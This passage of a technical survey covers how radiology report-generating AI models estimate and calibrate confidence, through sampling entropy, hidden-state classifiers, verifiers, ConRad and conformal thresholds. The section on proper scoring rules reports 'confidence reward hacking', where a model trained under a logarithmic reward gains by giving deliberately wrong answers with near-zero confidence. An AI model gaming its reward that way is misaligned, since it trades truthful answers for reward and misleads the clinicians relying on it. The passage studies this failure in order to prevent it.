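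Even for yes/no questions, low entropy doesn't rule out an error. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) asked five open models whether chest X-rays showed a pneumothorax, which half of the 864 images did. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, answered "no" every time and so missed all 432 cases. Qwen's average confidence was 97.6%, but its accuracy was 50%. Its explanations were fluent, and they often described the sign of a collapsed lung and then stated that it was absent.

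### Agreement across several drafts

Sampling several answers and comparing their meanings avoids the wording problem. *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (2025) describes a version for questions about medical images. The model answers the same question several times at a high temperature, a program groups the answers by meaning, and the score is the entropy of the groups' shares. If eight of ten answers report an effusion and two deny it, the entropy is 0.50. If all ten report it, the entropy is zero, even if the wording varies.

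A report makes many claims at once, and two drafts may order them differently or leave some out. Wang and colleagues therefore used GREEN, the metric that counts matched findings and significant errors, to compare the original draft with T further drafts for the same X-ray:

Report uncertainty = (1/T) × Σₜ [1 − GREEN(draft, sample t)]

Each sample takes the place of the reference report. If a draft's average GREEN score against the samples is 0.7, its uncertainty is 0.3. The researchers drew ten samples at temperature 1 and found that accuracy leveled off at about seven. The method requires no training or access to the generator's internals, but it requires extra drafts and a GREEN comparison for each. Ten comparisons would take about 10 to 40 seconds at the speed Ostmeier and colleagues reported.

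Wang and colleagues tested the score by correlating it with each draft's GREEN score, which compares the draft with the real reference report. A useful uncertainty score should correlate strongly and negatively with GREEN. For the model RaDialog, the correlation was −0.53, compared with −0.33 for token entropy and −0.39 for a method that checks whether the samples use similar words.

Part of that lead probably comes from using GREEN on both sides of the comparison. With RadCliQ as the measure of draft quality instead, the correlations were −0.41 for the GREEN-based score and −0.37 for word similarity. Comparing words takes much less computation and may work nearly as well.

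Rejecting the most uncertain fifth of RaDialog's drafts raised the average GREEN score by the 10% described earlier, and a second model's score rose by 9.2%. These gains are relative, and the original reports in one of the study's tests averaged 0.294, so a 10% gain is only about 0.03. Rejecting uncertain drafts also reduced the share of drafts that mentioned a prior exam, while rejecting drafts at random did not.

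### A worked sentence

For single sentences, Wang and colleagues used the entities that RadGraph extracts. The score is the average share of a sentence's entities that the samples lack:

Sentence uncertainty = (1/T) × Σₜ [1 − (entities of the sentence also in sample t) / (entities of the sentence)]

An entity counts as a match only if its label, such as present or absent, is the same. Take the sentence "There is a small left pleural effusion" from the sample draft. It has four entities: "small", "left", "pleural" and "effusion". Suppose the ten samples describe the effusion as follows and don't use these words elsewhere:

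| Number of samples | Description | Entities without a match | Uncertainty per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Small left pleural effusion | None | 0 |
| 3 | Small right pleural effusion | "left" | 0.25 |
| 3 | No pleural effusion | "small", "left" and "effusion" (now absent) | 0.75 |

The sentence's uncertainty is (4 × 0 + 3 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.75) / 10 = 0.30.

A weakness of the formula is that it matches entities anywhere in a sample, regardless of the relations between them. If the three samples with a right effusion in the example also said "The left lung is clear", the word "left" would match. The formula would then miss the disagreement about the side, and the uncertainty would fall to about 0.23.

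In 82.9% of RaDialog's reports, the sentence with the highest uncertainty was also the one with the lowest factual precision, meaning the smallest share of entities that matched the reference report. This figure is probably too high because of how the researchers scored sentences in which RadGraph finds no entities, such as "The patient is status post sternotomy" (a past operation through the breastbone). They gave these sentences the highest possible uncertainty, 1, and a precision of −1, lower than any other sentence could get. Any report with such a sentence is therefore likely to count as a success, and the researchers don't report the result without these sentences.

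Low uncertainty was a much weaker sign that a sentence was correct. The sentence with the lowest uncertainty had the highest precision in only 59.1% of reports. The second model's results were similar, at 81.2% and 59.6%. A radiologist could use the score to choose which sentences to check first, but not to decide which ones to skip.

### Errors that every draft repeats

Sampling measures how much a model's answers vary, not whether they are right. Suppose an effusion is on the right, but the model misreads the image and writes "left" 95% of the time. In about 60% of cases (0.95¹⁰), ten independent samples will all contain "left", so the false sentence gets an uncertainty of zero. A thousand samples would only give a more precise estimate of how often the model writes "left".

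*A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (Lawal, Oli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to identify the part of the bowel in an image. The correct answer was "cecum", but eight of ten sampled answers were "colon" and two were "cecum". A method that checks for contradictions between samples gave the wrong answer a risk of 0.105 on a scale from 0 to 1.

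The pneumothorax failure that Kale and Bajwa found would be just as hard to catch by repeated sampling. On images with a pneumothorax, Qwen gave "yes" an average probability of 2.6%. For an image with exactly that probability, ten samples would all be "no" about 77% of the time.

In Wang and colleagues' study, the uncertainty score also performed worst on pneumothorax. Its correlation with GREEN was only −0.08 among reports with a pneumothorax, compared with −0.68 among reports with no abnormal finding, so it was nearly useless for one of the most urgent findings on a chest X-ray. The researchers suggest that RaDialog was trained on too few examples of it, since pneumothorax made up only about 1% of positive cases.

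### ReXTrust and the generator's hidden states

A model's hidden states can contain information that doesn't affect its answer. Kale and Bajwa trained a simple classifier on hidden states to predict whether an image showed a pneumothorax. On a dataset where radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.716 for Qwen and 0.746 for HuatuoGPT, even though both models had again answered "no" every time. It did better for the two models that could detect pneumothorax, reaching 0.851 and 0.891.

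Such classifiers can learn shortcuts. In the first dataset, many patients with a pneumothorax already had a chest drain, which is easier to see than the pneumothorax itself. Without those images, the AUROC for Qwen fell from 0.545 to 0.421, although only 92 positive images remained.

ReXTrust applies the same idea to the statements in a report:

1. A program splits MedVersa's report into single findings. "No pneumonia or pleural effusion" becomes two.
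2. For each token of a finding, it takes the hidden state from layer 16, a list of 4,096 numbers, and compresses it to 1,024.
3. A self-attention module, which lets the numbers for each token depend on the other tokens, combines the information within the finding.
4. The program averages the results, and a final layer turns them into a risk between 0 and 1.

To get training examples of right and wrong findings, Hardy and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each finding with the radiologist's report. They counted a finding as a hallucination unless the report fully supported it. The training set covered 1,923 exams from 231 patients, and the test set covered 424 exams from 58 other patients.

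ReXTrust reached an AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.800 for RadFlag, which checks each finding against other sampled drafts. ReXTrust's AUROC was slightly higher, at 0.896, on findings that could affect treatment. But it was less reliable for some important subjects, even among the findings with its most extreme scores, where its F1 was 0.91 for pneumonia but only 0.62 for pneumothorax and 0.58 for tubes.

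The labeled examples probably mattered most to this result. EigenScore, which measures how much the hidden states vary between samples but doesn't learn from labeled errors, reached only 0.603, below plain token entropy, so access to hidden states doesn't explain the result by itself. The self-attention module made little difference, since a version without it reached 0.868.

Lawal and colleagues found an even larger lead when they retrained ReXTrust for each of five models that answered questions about endoscopy images. Its AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.93, while RadFlag averaged 0.46 and semantic entropy 0.49, no better than guessing. But the comparison favors ReXTrust because GREEN provided the labels for both training and testing, so ReXTrust could learn GREEN's labeling patterns, which the sampling methods could not do. GREEN was also built for radiology reports, not for short answers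 about the bowel.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues found smaller differences between methods when they measured how well confidence scores for MedGemma's chest X-ray reports correlated with the reports' GREEN scores. A classifier trained on hidden states reached a correlation of 0.372, compared with 0.340 for average token probability and 0.333 for agreement across samples, with overlapping confidence intervals. Asking the model whether its report was true, and using the probability of "true" as the score, gave only 0.166. Hidden states may therefore help less with whole reports than with single findings.

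Some developers estimate confidence from a model's internal signals without training a classifier on errors. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that drafts radiology reports, with a confidence measure based partly on how widely the model spreads its attention over the preceding tokens. Some tokens attract attention regardless of their content, which can make the model look more confident than it should, so the developers correct for this. They call the result "a relative trust indicator, not a calibrated probability of correctness."

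### A verifier for each sentence

Thomas and colleagues trained a separate model, called a verifier, that works without access to the generator's internals. They adapted it from process reward models, which researchers developed to check mathematical solutions one step at a time. In their version, each sentence of the report is a step.

The verifier is a small language model with 0.5 or 3 billion parameters. It receives the indication, technique and comparison sections, followed by the draft's sentences in order. After each sentence it predicts "1" for correct or "0" for wrong, and the probability of "1" is the sentence's score:

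pᵢ = P("1" | clinical text, sentences 1 to i, labels of the earlier sentences)

During training, the earlier sentences come with their labels. In use, the verifier has to supply them itself. Training minimizes the binary cross-entropy, where yᵢ is 1 for a correct sentence and 0 for a wrong one:

Loss = −Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

The loss is large when the verifier gives a high probability to a wrong sentence or a low probability to a correct one.

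The labels came from RadNLI, a model that predicts whether one radiology sentence follows from another. A draft sentence counted as correct if at least one sentence in the reference report entailed it. RadNLI was 80.0% accurate on its own test set, slightly better than GPT-4o at 77.5%, so many labels are probably wrong. The rule also counts true findings as incorrect if the radiologist left them out. "No pleural effusion or pneumothorax" can be counted as incorrect if the reference puts the two findings in separate sentences, because neither sentence entails the whole statement.

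Most of the sentences generated by MAIRA-2 in this experiment were labeled "correct". The researchers removed some of the correct sentences until the two classes were about equal, which left 203,205 sentences for training and 1,465 for testing. They then applied the same verifiers, without retraining them, to reports by another model, CheXagent-8B.

| Method | AUROC on MAIRA-2 | AUROC on CheXagent | Accuracy on CheXagent |
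|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on token statistics | 0.701 | Not reported | Not reported |
| ReXTrust | 0.819 | 0.411 | 80.5% |
| Verifier, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.834 | 0.729 | 70.0% |
| Verifier, 3 billion parameters | 0.841 | 0.754 | 69.9% |

On MAIRA-2's reports, the verifiers outperform ReXTrust only slightly, and the confidence intervals overlap. But the experiment shows that a small text model can match a method that uses the generator's hidden states, at least on these labels.

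ReXTrust's 80.5% accuracy on CheXagent is misleading because it labeled every sentence correct, and 80.5% of them were. Its AUROC was below chance. This failure isn't surprising, because models encode information differently, and a pattern that signals an error in MAIRA-2 may not signal one in CheXagent. The good results after retraining in the endoscopy study suggest that the method works but must be retrained for each generator.

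The verifiers could still rank CheXagent's sentences, but less well. A verifier can take text from any generator as input, but generators differ in their writing patterns and typical mistakes. A hospital that switches to a new generator would need to retest the verifier.

### Rejecting whole reports

To decide which reports to reject, a program has to combine each report's sentence scores into one. Thomas and colleagues tried the average, the minimum and the geometric mean. One of their example reports has sentence scores of 0.020, 0.955, 0.922, 0.210 and 0.916, which give an average of 0.60, a minimum of 0.02 and a geometric mean of 0.32. The average can hide one very doubtful sentence among several routine ones, while the minimum depends only on the lowest-scoring sentence.

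In the tests, the average worked best for CheXbert F1. The table shows the scores of the remaining reports after rejecting the worst 10% or 20%. Without rejection, CheXbert F1 was 0.329 and RadGraph F1 was 0.222.

| Score used for rejection | CheXbert F1, 10% rejected | CheXbert F1, 20% rejected | RadGraph F1, 20% rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, average | 0.344 | 0.358 | 0.225 |
| ReXTrust, average | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.222 |
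| Token entropy | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.226 |

The verifier raised CheXbert F1 the most, but RadGraph F1 barely changed. CheXbert F1 had poor results in the CLARITY study, so the gain is weak evidence that the remaining reports were safer.

Token entropy raised RadGraph F1 slightly more than the verifier did, but it lowered CheXbert F1. This is probably because the reports with the lowest entropy are formulaic descriptions of normal X-rays, which match the wording of many reference reports but contain few of the abnormalities that CheXbert F1 counts. Rejecting high-entropy reports could therefore remove the reports on sicker patients first.

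### What a verifier can learn from text alone

Thomas and colleagues define the task as judging a sentence against the X-ray and the clinical text, but their verifier takes only text as input. They list adding the images as future work.

A text-only verifier can still learn that "no pneumothorax" is usually true and that some findings are more likely with a particular indication. It could also detect that "the lungs are clear" contradicts a later mention of an opacity, or that a draft describes a change when the comparison section lists no earlier exam. The other sentences in the draft also give it some indirect information about the image, because the generator had the X-ray as input when it wrote them.

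The example scores suggest that the verifier relies heavily on what reports usually include. In one draft, "No effusion" scored 0.941 and "No pneumothorax" 0.881, while "The thoracic spine demonstrates mild degenerative changes" scored 0.094. Such changes are common, but radiologists often don't mention them, so RadNLI would often label a true sentence about them as wrong. A statement can therefore score low because it is unlikely to appear in a reference report, rather than because it is likely to be false.

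Removing parts of the clinical text had little effect. For the larger verifier, AUROC fell from 0.841 to 0.825 without the indication and to 0.823 without the technique section. Removing the comparison section made no difference, so there is no sign that the verifier learned to use it to catch invented comparisons. Most of the useful information evidently came from the draft itself.

A verifier that reads only text can't distinguish two patients whose clinical text and drafts are identical. Suppose 100 exams have the same indication and the same draft, which reports a small left effusion, but only 70 of the patients have one. The verifier must give that sentence the same score in all 100 cases. The best possible score is 0.70, which would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't separate the 70 correct drafts from the 30 wrong ones.

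Lotfinia and colleagues measured this limit by asking MedGemma-27B-text, a medical model, questions about chest X-rays without giving it the images. It scored 91.8% on a set of questions where every finding was present, because it nearly always answered "yes". When the questions covered both present and absent findings, its balanced accuracy was 49.4%, no better than chance. It did somewhat better at judging whether whole report sentences were correct. However, when it gave an answer on a false sentence that could be detected only with the image, it rejected the sentence just 33.1% of the time.

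The verifier's AUROC of 0.84 is consistent with this because the test set mixes routine negative statements, which are usually correct, with specific positive ones, which are wrong more often. A verifier can therefore rank many pairs correctly just by recognizing the type of sentence. A harder test would compare identical sentences from different patients, such as 50 true and 50 false reports of a small left effusion. Thomas and colleagues didn't run that test. Until someone does, a high score from a text-only verifier is poor evidence that a finding is on the correct side, and checking the side requires a radiologist or a verifier that takes the X-ray as input.

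## Making a model's confidence match its accuracy

Most of the tests described so far measured how well confidence scores rank statements, not whether the scores match the model's accuracy. To improve that match, developers can train a model to state more accurate confidence scores or adjust its scores after training.

### Expected and rank-calibration error

The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). A program sorts statements into groups with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, give the formula, which in plain notation is

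ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of statements in group m and N is the total. Suppose a model assigns three levels of confidence to 20 sentences:

| Stated confidence | Sentences | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is (10/20) × 0.20 + (5/20) × 0 + (5/20) × 0.10 = 0.125. The model was overconfident at 0.90 and underconfident at 0.30, but the ECE doesn't show this because it includes only the size of each gap.

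In *Uncertainty in Language Models*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced rank-calibration error, which measures how far the order of answers by confidence differs from their order by average correctness. It is zero if accuracy falls whenever confidence does, and 0.5 for a continuous score unrelated to correctness. Since only the order matters, it also works for scores that aren't probabilities, such as entropy, and for answers that are partly correct. Wang and colleagues used it to evaluate their sampling-based scores for radiology reports.

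A scoring method can have an excellent ECE and still fail to rank correct sentences above incorrect ones, or the reverse. The table compares the example with two other ways to score the same 20 sentences, 12 of which are correct.

| Confidence assigned | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.60 or 0.30, as above | 0.125 | 0.63 |
| 0.60 for every sentence | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 for each correct sentence, 0.10 for each wrong one | 0.52 | 1.00 |

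The constant score has no calibration error, but it can't be used to find wrong sentences. The scores of 0.20 and 0.10 are far too low, even though they rank the sentences perfectly. Huang, Li and colleagues proved that a score's rank-calibration error and ECE can take any pair of values above zero and up to 0.5, so knowing one is little help in estimating the other.

### Proper scoring rules

To train a model to state accurate confidence, developers need a reward that is highest, on average, when the model's stated confidence equals its chance of being correct. Such a reward is called a proper scoring rule.

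A simple reward adds the model's stated confidence when a statement is correct and subtracts it when the statement is wrong. If a statement has a 70% chance of being correct, the expected reward for stating a confidence of q is 0.7q − 0.3q = 0.4q, which is highest at q = 1. Training on this reward would therefore push the model to claim certainty whenever it was more likely right than wrong, instead of stating its actual chance of being right.

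The logarithmic score, which *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) lists among the proper scoring rules, avoids this. The reward is log q for a correct statement and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. If the chance of being correct is p, the expected reward is

E(q) = p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)

To find its highest point, set the derivative with respect to q to zero:

p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q) = 0

Multiplying out gives p(1 − q) = q(1 − p), so q = p. The second derivative is negative everywhere, so this is the only maximum. For p = 0.7, the expected reward is −0.69 at a confidence of 0.5, −0.61 at 0.7, −0.76 at 0.9 and −1.39 at 0.99. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used this reward to train a language model on trivia questions. Because the penalty for a wrong statement grows without limit as its confidence approaches 100%, the paper kept the confidence slightly away from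 0 and 1 when calculating the reward.

The logarithmic score can favor deliberately wrong answers if training also changes the answers. An answer with a 70% chance of being correct earns at best −0.61 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near zero earns almost 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking and show that it can occur on practical datasets in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. Adding one point for each correct answer doesn't always prevent it. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct would then earn at best −0.07 on average, still less than a deliberately wrong one.

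One reward that removes the incentive gives the same point for a correct answer but subtracts the Brier score, another proper scoring rule. The Brier score is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). When the confidence equals the chance p of being correct, the expected reward is p², which always rises with p.

### ConRad

A report generator trained this way could, in principle, learn to write nonsense and give it a confidence of zero. ConRad, which Bani-Harouni and colleagues published in March 2026, avoids the problem by training only the confidence:

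1. MedGemma, here a version with 4 billion parameters, writes the findings section from a patient's chest X-rays and the reason for the exam, then adds a whole number from 0 to 10 as its confidence.
2. GREEN, the metric based on matched findings and significant errors, compares the draft with the reference report and gives it a score s from 0 to 1.
3. A program converts the confidence to a value q between 0 and 1 and calculates the reward, 100 × [s log q + (1 − s) log(1 − q)].
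4. Group relative policy optimization, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, makes better-rewarded confidence numbers more likely. The update ignores the words of the report.

The derivation above still applies, with the expected GREEN score in place of p. For a draft with a GREEN score of 0.25, a confidence of 9 receives −175 and a confidence of 3 receives −57. Training used 3,000 exams.

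The table compares ConRad with three alternatives on MIMIC-CXR. The correlation is between a draft's confidence and its GREEN score.

| Method | ECE | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the untrained model for its confidence | 0.642 | 0.136 |
| Supervised training on GREEN scores | 0.206 | 0.160 |
| Probe (a classifier on hidden states) | 0.121 | 0.372 |
| ConRad | 0.106 | 0.431 |

Supervised training probably did worse because it treats each number as a separate label. If the right answer is 3, it counts 4 as just as wrong as 10, whereas ConRad's reward falls gradually with distance from the right answer. ConRad's lead over the probe is small, and the confidence intervals overlap for both measures. But ConRad is more practical because the confidence appears in the model's output, so a hospital doesn't need access to the hidden states.

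The drop in ECE from 0.642 to 0.106 is limited evidence that ConRad's scores are useful. Its drafts had an average GREEN score of 0.252, so giving every draft a confidence score of 3 out of 10 would have produced an ECE of about 0.05, half of ConRad's. The correlation of 0.431 is better evidence, although it leaves most of the variation in GREEN scores unexplained.

The quality of the drafts stayed about the same during training, with an average GREEN score of 0.257 before and 0.252 after. But MedGemma scored 0.283 when it wrote a report without stating its confidence. Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that the scores differ because giving a confidence number is too unlike the tasks MedGemma was originally trained on.

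### Confidence for single sentences

A second version of ConRad gives a confidence score after every sentence. Its reward is the average logarithmic score over the sentences, with a modified GREEN used to label whether the reference report supports each one. ECE fell from 0.438 to 0.239, but AUROC rose only from 0.558 to 0.633, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues report how many sentences remain above several thresholds and what share of them the reference supports. Subtracting these figures from one another gives the approximate accuracy at each level:

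| Stated confidence | Sentences | Supported by the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53 | 64% |
| 8–9 | 2,053 | 56% |
| 6–7 | 2,528 | 40% |
| 0–5 | 1,683 | 28% |

The confidence levels are in the right order, but the numbers are still too high. A radiologist who saw "8 out of 10" would expect about four in five such sentences to be correct, but the reference supported little more than half.

Keeping only the trained model's 53 full-confidence sentences lowered the GREEN score from 0.262 to 0.097, because so many findings were missing. Training still made the confidence scores more informative. Before training, the model gave full confidence to 1,379 sentences, and the reference supported 44.7% of them, barely more than the 42.5% for all its sentences.

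### A second dataset and three clinicians

Bani-Harouni and colleagues also tested the report-level version on IU-Xray, the smaller collection from Indiana, without further training. ECE was 0.034, compared with 0.310 for the untrained model. This suggests the results don't depend entirely on one hospital's data, though calibration was, oddly, better on IU-Xray than on MIMIC-CXR. The untrained model's ECE was also about half as large on IU-Xray, so the drafts there may have scored higher and come closer to the confidence the models tended to state. The paper gives no correlation or AUROC for this test, so it doesn't show whether ConRad's confidence was higher for good IU-Xray drafts than for bad ones.

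For the clinical comparison, three raters scored every sentence of 50 reports on a five-point scale from "reject" to "accept". The researchers compared the model's confidence with the average rating and with a stricter measure that counted a report as acceptable only if most raters gave every sentence at least 4.

| Clinical measure | Method | Rank correlation | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
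| Average rating | Untrained model | 0.069 | 0.519 | 0.537 |
| Average rating | ConRad | 0.268 | 0.644 | 0.099 |
| Every sentence accepted | Untrained model | −0.036 | 0.489 | 0.842 |
| Every sentence accepted | ConRad | 0.103 | 0.610 | 0.220 |

These correlations are weak, although the abstract calls ConRad's scores "well aligned with clinicians' judgment". With 50 reports, a correlation of 0.268 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 0.5, and the interval for 0.103 easily includes zero. ConRad did better than the untrained model on every measure, but the test is too small to show that its confidence scores could safely be used to decide which drafts get a quick review.

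### Calibrated to GREEN, not to clinical truth

The most important limitation of ConRad is that its confidence predicts a draft's GREEN score rather than the chance that the draft is correct. Suppose every draft with a confidence of 50% has a GREEN score of exactly 0.5. The confidence is perfectly calibrated, but each draft has as many significant errors as matched findings, and none is fit to sign. The confidence would be just as well calibrated if half of these drafts scored 1 and the other half 0. A radiologist would want to know which situation applied but couldn't tell from the confidence.

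Errors and omissions in the reference reports also affect a model's confidence. Suppose 100 drafts correctly report mild wear in the spine, but only 30 of the reference reports mention it. If a model is trained to predict whether the reference supports a sentence, its ideal confidence in that finding is 30%, even though the finding is true in all 100 cases, so better training wouldn't fix the mismatch. The problem extends beyond trivial findings, since the radiologists in the CLARITY study rejected almost a third of the reference reports.

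Developers could instead have radiologists check drafts against the images, then calibrate the model's confidence to their judgments. Having radiologists review thousands of training examples would be expensive, but correcting a finished model's confidence scores should take far fewer examples.

### Correcting scores after training

Post-hoc calibration converts a model's scores to probabilities without changing the model. Developers collect scores for statements known to be right or wrong, fit a curve that relates a statement's score to its probability of being right, and apply the curve to new scores. Platt scaling, or logistic calibration, fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down as the score goes up, so it can follow less regular patterns but needs more data.

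*Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) shows how well an automated judge's confidence can match its accuracy. Huang, Yang and colleagues asked Jev, a commercial model that answers set questions with probabilities, whether a chest X-ray report supported a given sentence. Of the 19,513 sentences, 10,790 came unchanged from the report and 8,723 contained an inserted error, such as a wrong side or a false negation.

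Jev's raw probabilities were far too confident. It placed 12,377 sentences in the lowest-risk group, with an average error probability of 0.4%, but 16.7% of them contained an error. The researchers fitted the corrections on half of the exams and tested them on the other half:

| Jev's probabilities | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.1235 | 0.8858 |
| After logistic calibration | 0.0129 | 0.8858 |
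| After isotonic regression | 0.0077 | 0.8858 |

Isotonic regression cut ECE by 94% but didn't change the AUROC. Both methods keep the sentences in nearly the same order, so they can't make a judge better at separating correct sentences from incorrect ones. The same correction could bring ConRad's sentence scores closer to the observed accuracy, for example by turning a score of 8 into about 56%, but its AUROC would stay near 0.633.

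Histogram binning can change how answers rank, because it sorts them into bins by confidence score and replaces each score with the bin's average correctness. If medium-confidence answers are correct less often than low-confidence ones, they move below them. Huang, Li and colleagues applied binning to semantic entropy, a sampling-based score that groups answers by meaning, on trivia questions answered by GPT-3.5. Binning cut rank-calibration error from 0.059 to 0.026 when they measured correctness by word overlap. However, all answers in a bin get the same score, so the method loses any distinction between them.

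A correction can also fail when the rate or mix of errors changes. Almost 45% of the sentences in the Jev test had an error, and about a fifth of those errors were typos, repetitions or similar-sounding words, which Jev rarely flagged. Such errors probably make up most of those in its lowest-risk group. In a hospital where a tenth of the sentences are wrong and few contain typos, the corrected probabilities would overstate the risk. Hospitals would need to fit the correction on their own drafts and refit it when the report generator changes.

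Like the metrics discussed earlier, Jev needs a reference report, so it can help researchers compare models but can't check a draft for a new patient.

### Calibrating words such as "likely"

Radiologists usually express uncertainty in phrases such as "likely pneumonia" or "may represent edema" rather than percentages, and other doctors decide what to do partly on the basis of those phrases. Wang, Lam and colleagues studied whether such phrases are calibrated, using 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from a Boston hospital. The scans in each pair were at most 12 hours apart. They judged each X-ray report against the more detailed CT.

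The researchers used a survey of 142 radiologists to translate phrases such as "likely" into probabilities. Because people disagree about what these phrases mean, they represented each one as a range instead of a single number. A sentence containing "likely" therefore counts partly toward several confidence groups when they calculate expected calibration error (ECE).

The radiologists tended to be underconfident when they used words like "possibly" and overconfident when they used words like "likely". They were generally underconfident about common findings such as atelectasis and overconfident about ambiguous ones such as infection. The pattern varied among radiologists. A report generator trained on such reports could learn these habits.

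To improve calibration, Wang, Lam and colleagues calculated how ECE would change if one phrase replaced another, then searched for the best set of replacements. For edema, this meant replacing "present" or "likely" with "may". Such advice is easier for a radiologist to follow than a formula, but the study didn't test whether radiologists would follow it. CT reports are also an imperfect standard because they contain hedged statements themselves, and patients who need both scans within 12 hours aren't typical.

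The same method works for language models that choose from a fixed list of phrases. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-4o had an ECE of 0.52 when it stated a probability and 0.22 when it picked one of 12 phrases. Replacing phrases lowered the ECE further, to 0.10. On science questions, where the phrases were already well calibrated with an ECE of 0.07, replacing them made no real difference. These results come from a 2024 model answering text questions, so they are weak evidence of how well a newer model would hedge when reading an X-ray.

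Assigning probabilities to phrases is difficult. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) notes that experts rate the same phrase inconsistently, and instead has language models compare pairs of full sentences to estimate probabilities for 2,066 uncertain findings. Some differences in wording may also be meaningless. Jeong and colleagues, in their work on reporting styles, treat "consistent with atelectasis" and "likely represents atelectasis" as expressing essentially the same uncertainty.

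A hedge in an AI draft may reflect radiologists' uncertainty rather than the model's chance of error. *UR²-MLLM* (2026) presents a model trained to list the regions of a chest X-ray that radiologists described with words such as "may" or "cannot exclude". This can teach a model which findings radiologists consider doubtful. But if the model is poor at seeing something that radiologists find obvious, such as a pneumothorax, it would still have learned to write about it without a hedge.

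In *Quantifying Volumetric Risk*, Alijani, Aghaee Meibodi and Najjaran (2026) based the report's wording on measured uncertainty. Their software outlines brain tumors on MRI and calculates, for each part of the tumor, an interval meant to contain the true volume 90% of the time. The confidence level depends on the interval's width as a percentage of the estimated volume. Confidence is high below 35%, moderate from 35% to 60%, and low above 60%. For an estimate of 20 ml, an interval from 17 to 23 ml gives high confidence, and one from 13 to 27 ml gives low confidence. GPT-4o then writes the report, with instructions to use more cautious language when confidence is low.

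For ten cases, a radiologist rated how well each report's hedging matched the width of the interval, without knowing which version had produced the report. The average rating rose from 2.1 to 4.6 out of 5 when GPT-4o received the intervals. The other version had no information about the intervals, so this is close to a test of whether the model follows instructions. The intervals concern only volume, so a cautious phrase wouldn't warn a doctor that the diagnosis might be wrong. Alijani and colleagues treat the result as an indication of how the wording changes, not as clinical validation.

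## Setting thresholds with statistical guarantees

Using a confidence score means choosing a threshold for flagging sentences or approving drafts. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use past exams to choose this threshold so that the error rate on new exams stays below a set limit on average. The limit holds for any score, even a badly calibrated one, but with a poor score the system may approve very few drafts or delete most of a report.

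Researchers have applied these methods to radiology reports with four aims: to limit false alarms about correct sentences, to limit the share of bad drafts among those a system approves, to produce a set of drafts that includes at least one good one, and to remove doubtful claims from a draft. A guarantee for one aim doesn't apply to the others.

### How conformal prediction works

A developer first needs a calibration set of exams that the model did not train on and for which the right answer is known. Suppose the set has 99 exams. For each one, the developer finds the least cautious threshold that would have avoided an error, then sorts these 99 thresholds from least to most cautious. To avoid an error on 90% of new exams, the developer picks the 90th threshold.

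This works because a new exam also has such a value, although it is still unknown. If the new exam is like the others, its value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 90. For n calibration exams and an error limit of α, the right position is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

The assumption that the new exam is like the others is called exchangeability. It means that every order of the calibration exams and the new one is equally likely. Exams drawn at random from the same group of patients meet this condition. Including several exams from one patient can violate it, so Kontogeorgis and colleagues kept only each patient's first exam in the CLARITY study.

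Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method from simple errors to any loss with a known maximum, such as the share of a tumor that software misses. Their rule accepts a threshold λ if

n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here R(λ) is the average loss on the n calibration examples and B is the largest possible loss. The second term covers the case where the new example has that loss. With 99 examples, a maximum loss of 1 and a limit of 10%, the rule allows at most nine errors in the calibration set.

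The rule requires that a more cautious threshold never increases the loss. A program can then start with the least cautious threshold and stop at the first one that meets the limit (*Conformal Policy Control*, 2026).

The guarantee holds only on average across possible calibration sets. When Angelopoulos and colleagues used the rule to outline polyps (growths) in images of the gut, they set a limit of 10% on the share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, but the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many splits exceeded the limit. A hospital has only one calibration set and can't tell whether that set gives a threshold that meets the limit.

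### RadFlag and false alarms

RadFlag works in four steps:

1. The report generator writes one draft at a low temperature and ten more at a higher temperature.
2. GPT-4 decides whether each of the ten samples completely entails, partially entails or does not entail each sentence of the first draft.
3. The sentence's score is the number of samples that entail it completely or partially.
4. RadFlag flags the sentence if its score is below the threshold.

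RadFlag counts "mild cardiomegaly" as partially entailed by a sample that mentions "moderate cardiomegaly". It counts an abnormal finding as not entailed if the sample doesn't mention it, but a normal finding as completely entailed unless the sample contradicts it. It is therefore unlikely to flag a routine normal sentence, even a false one.

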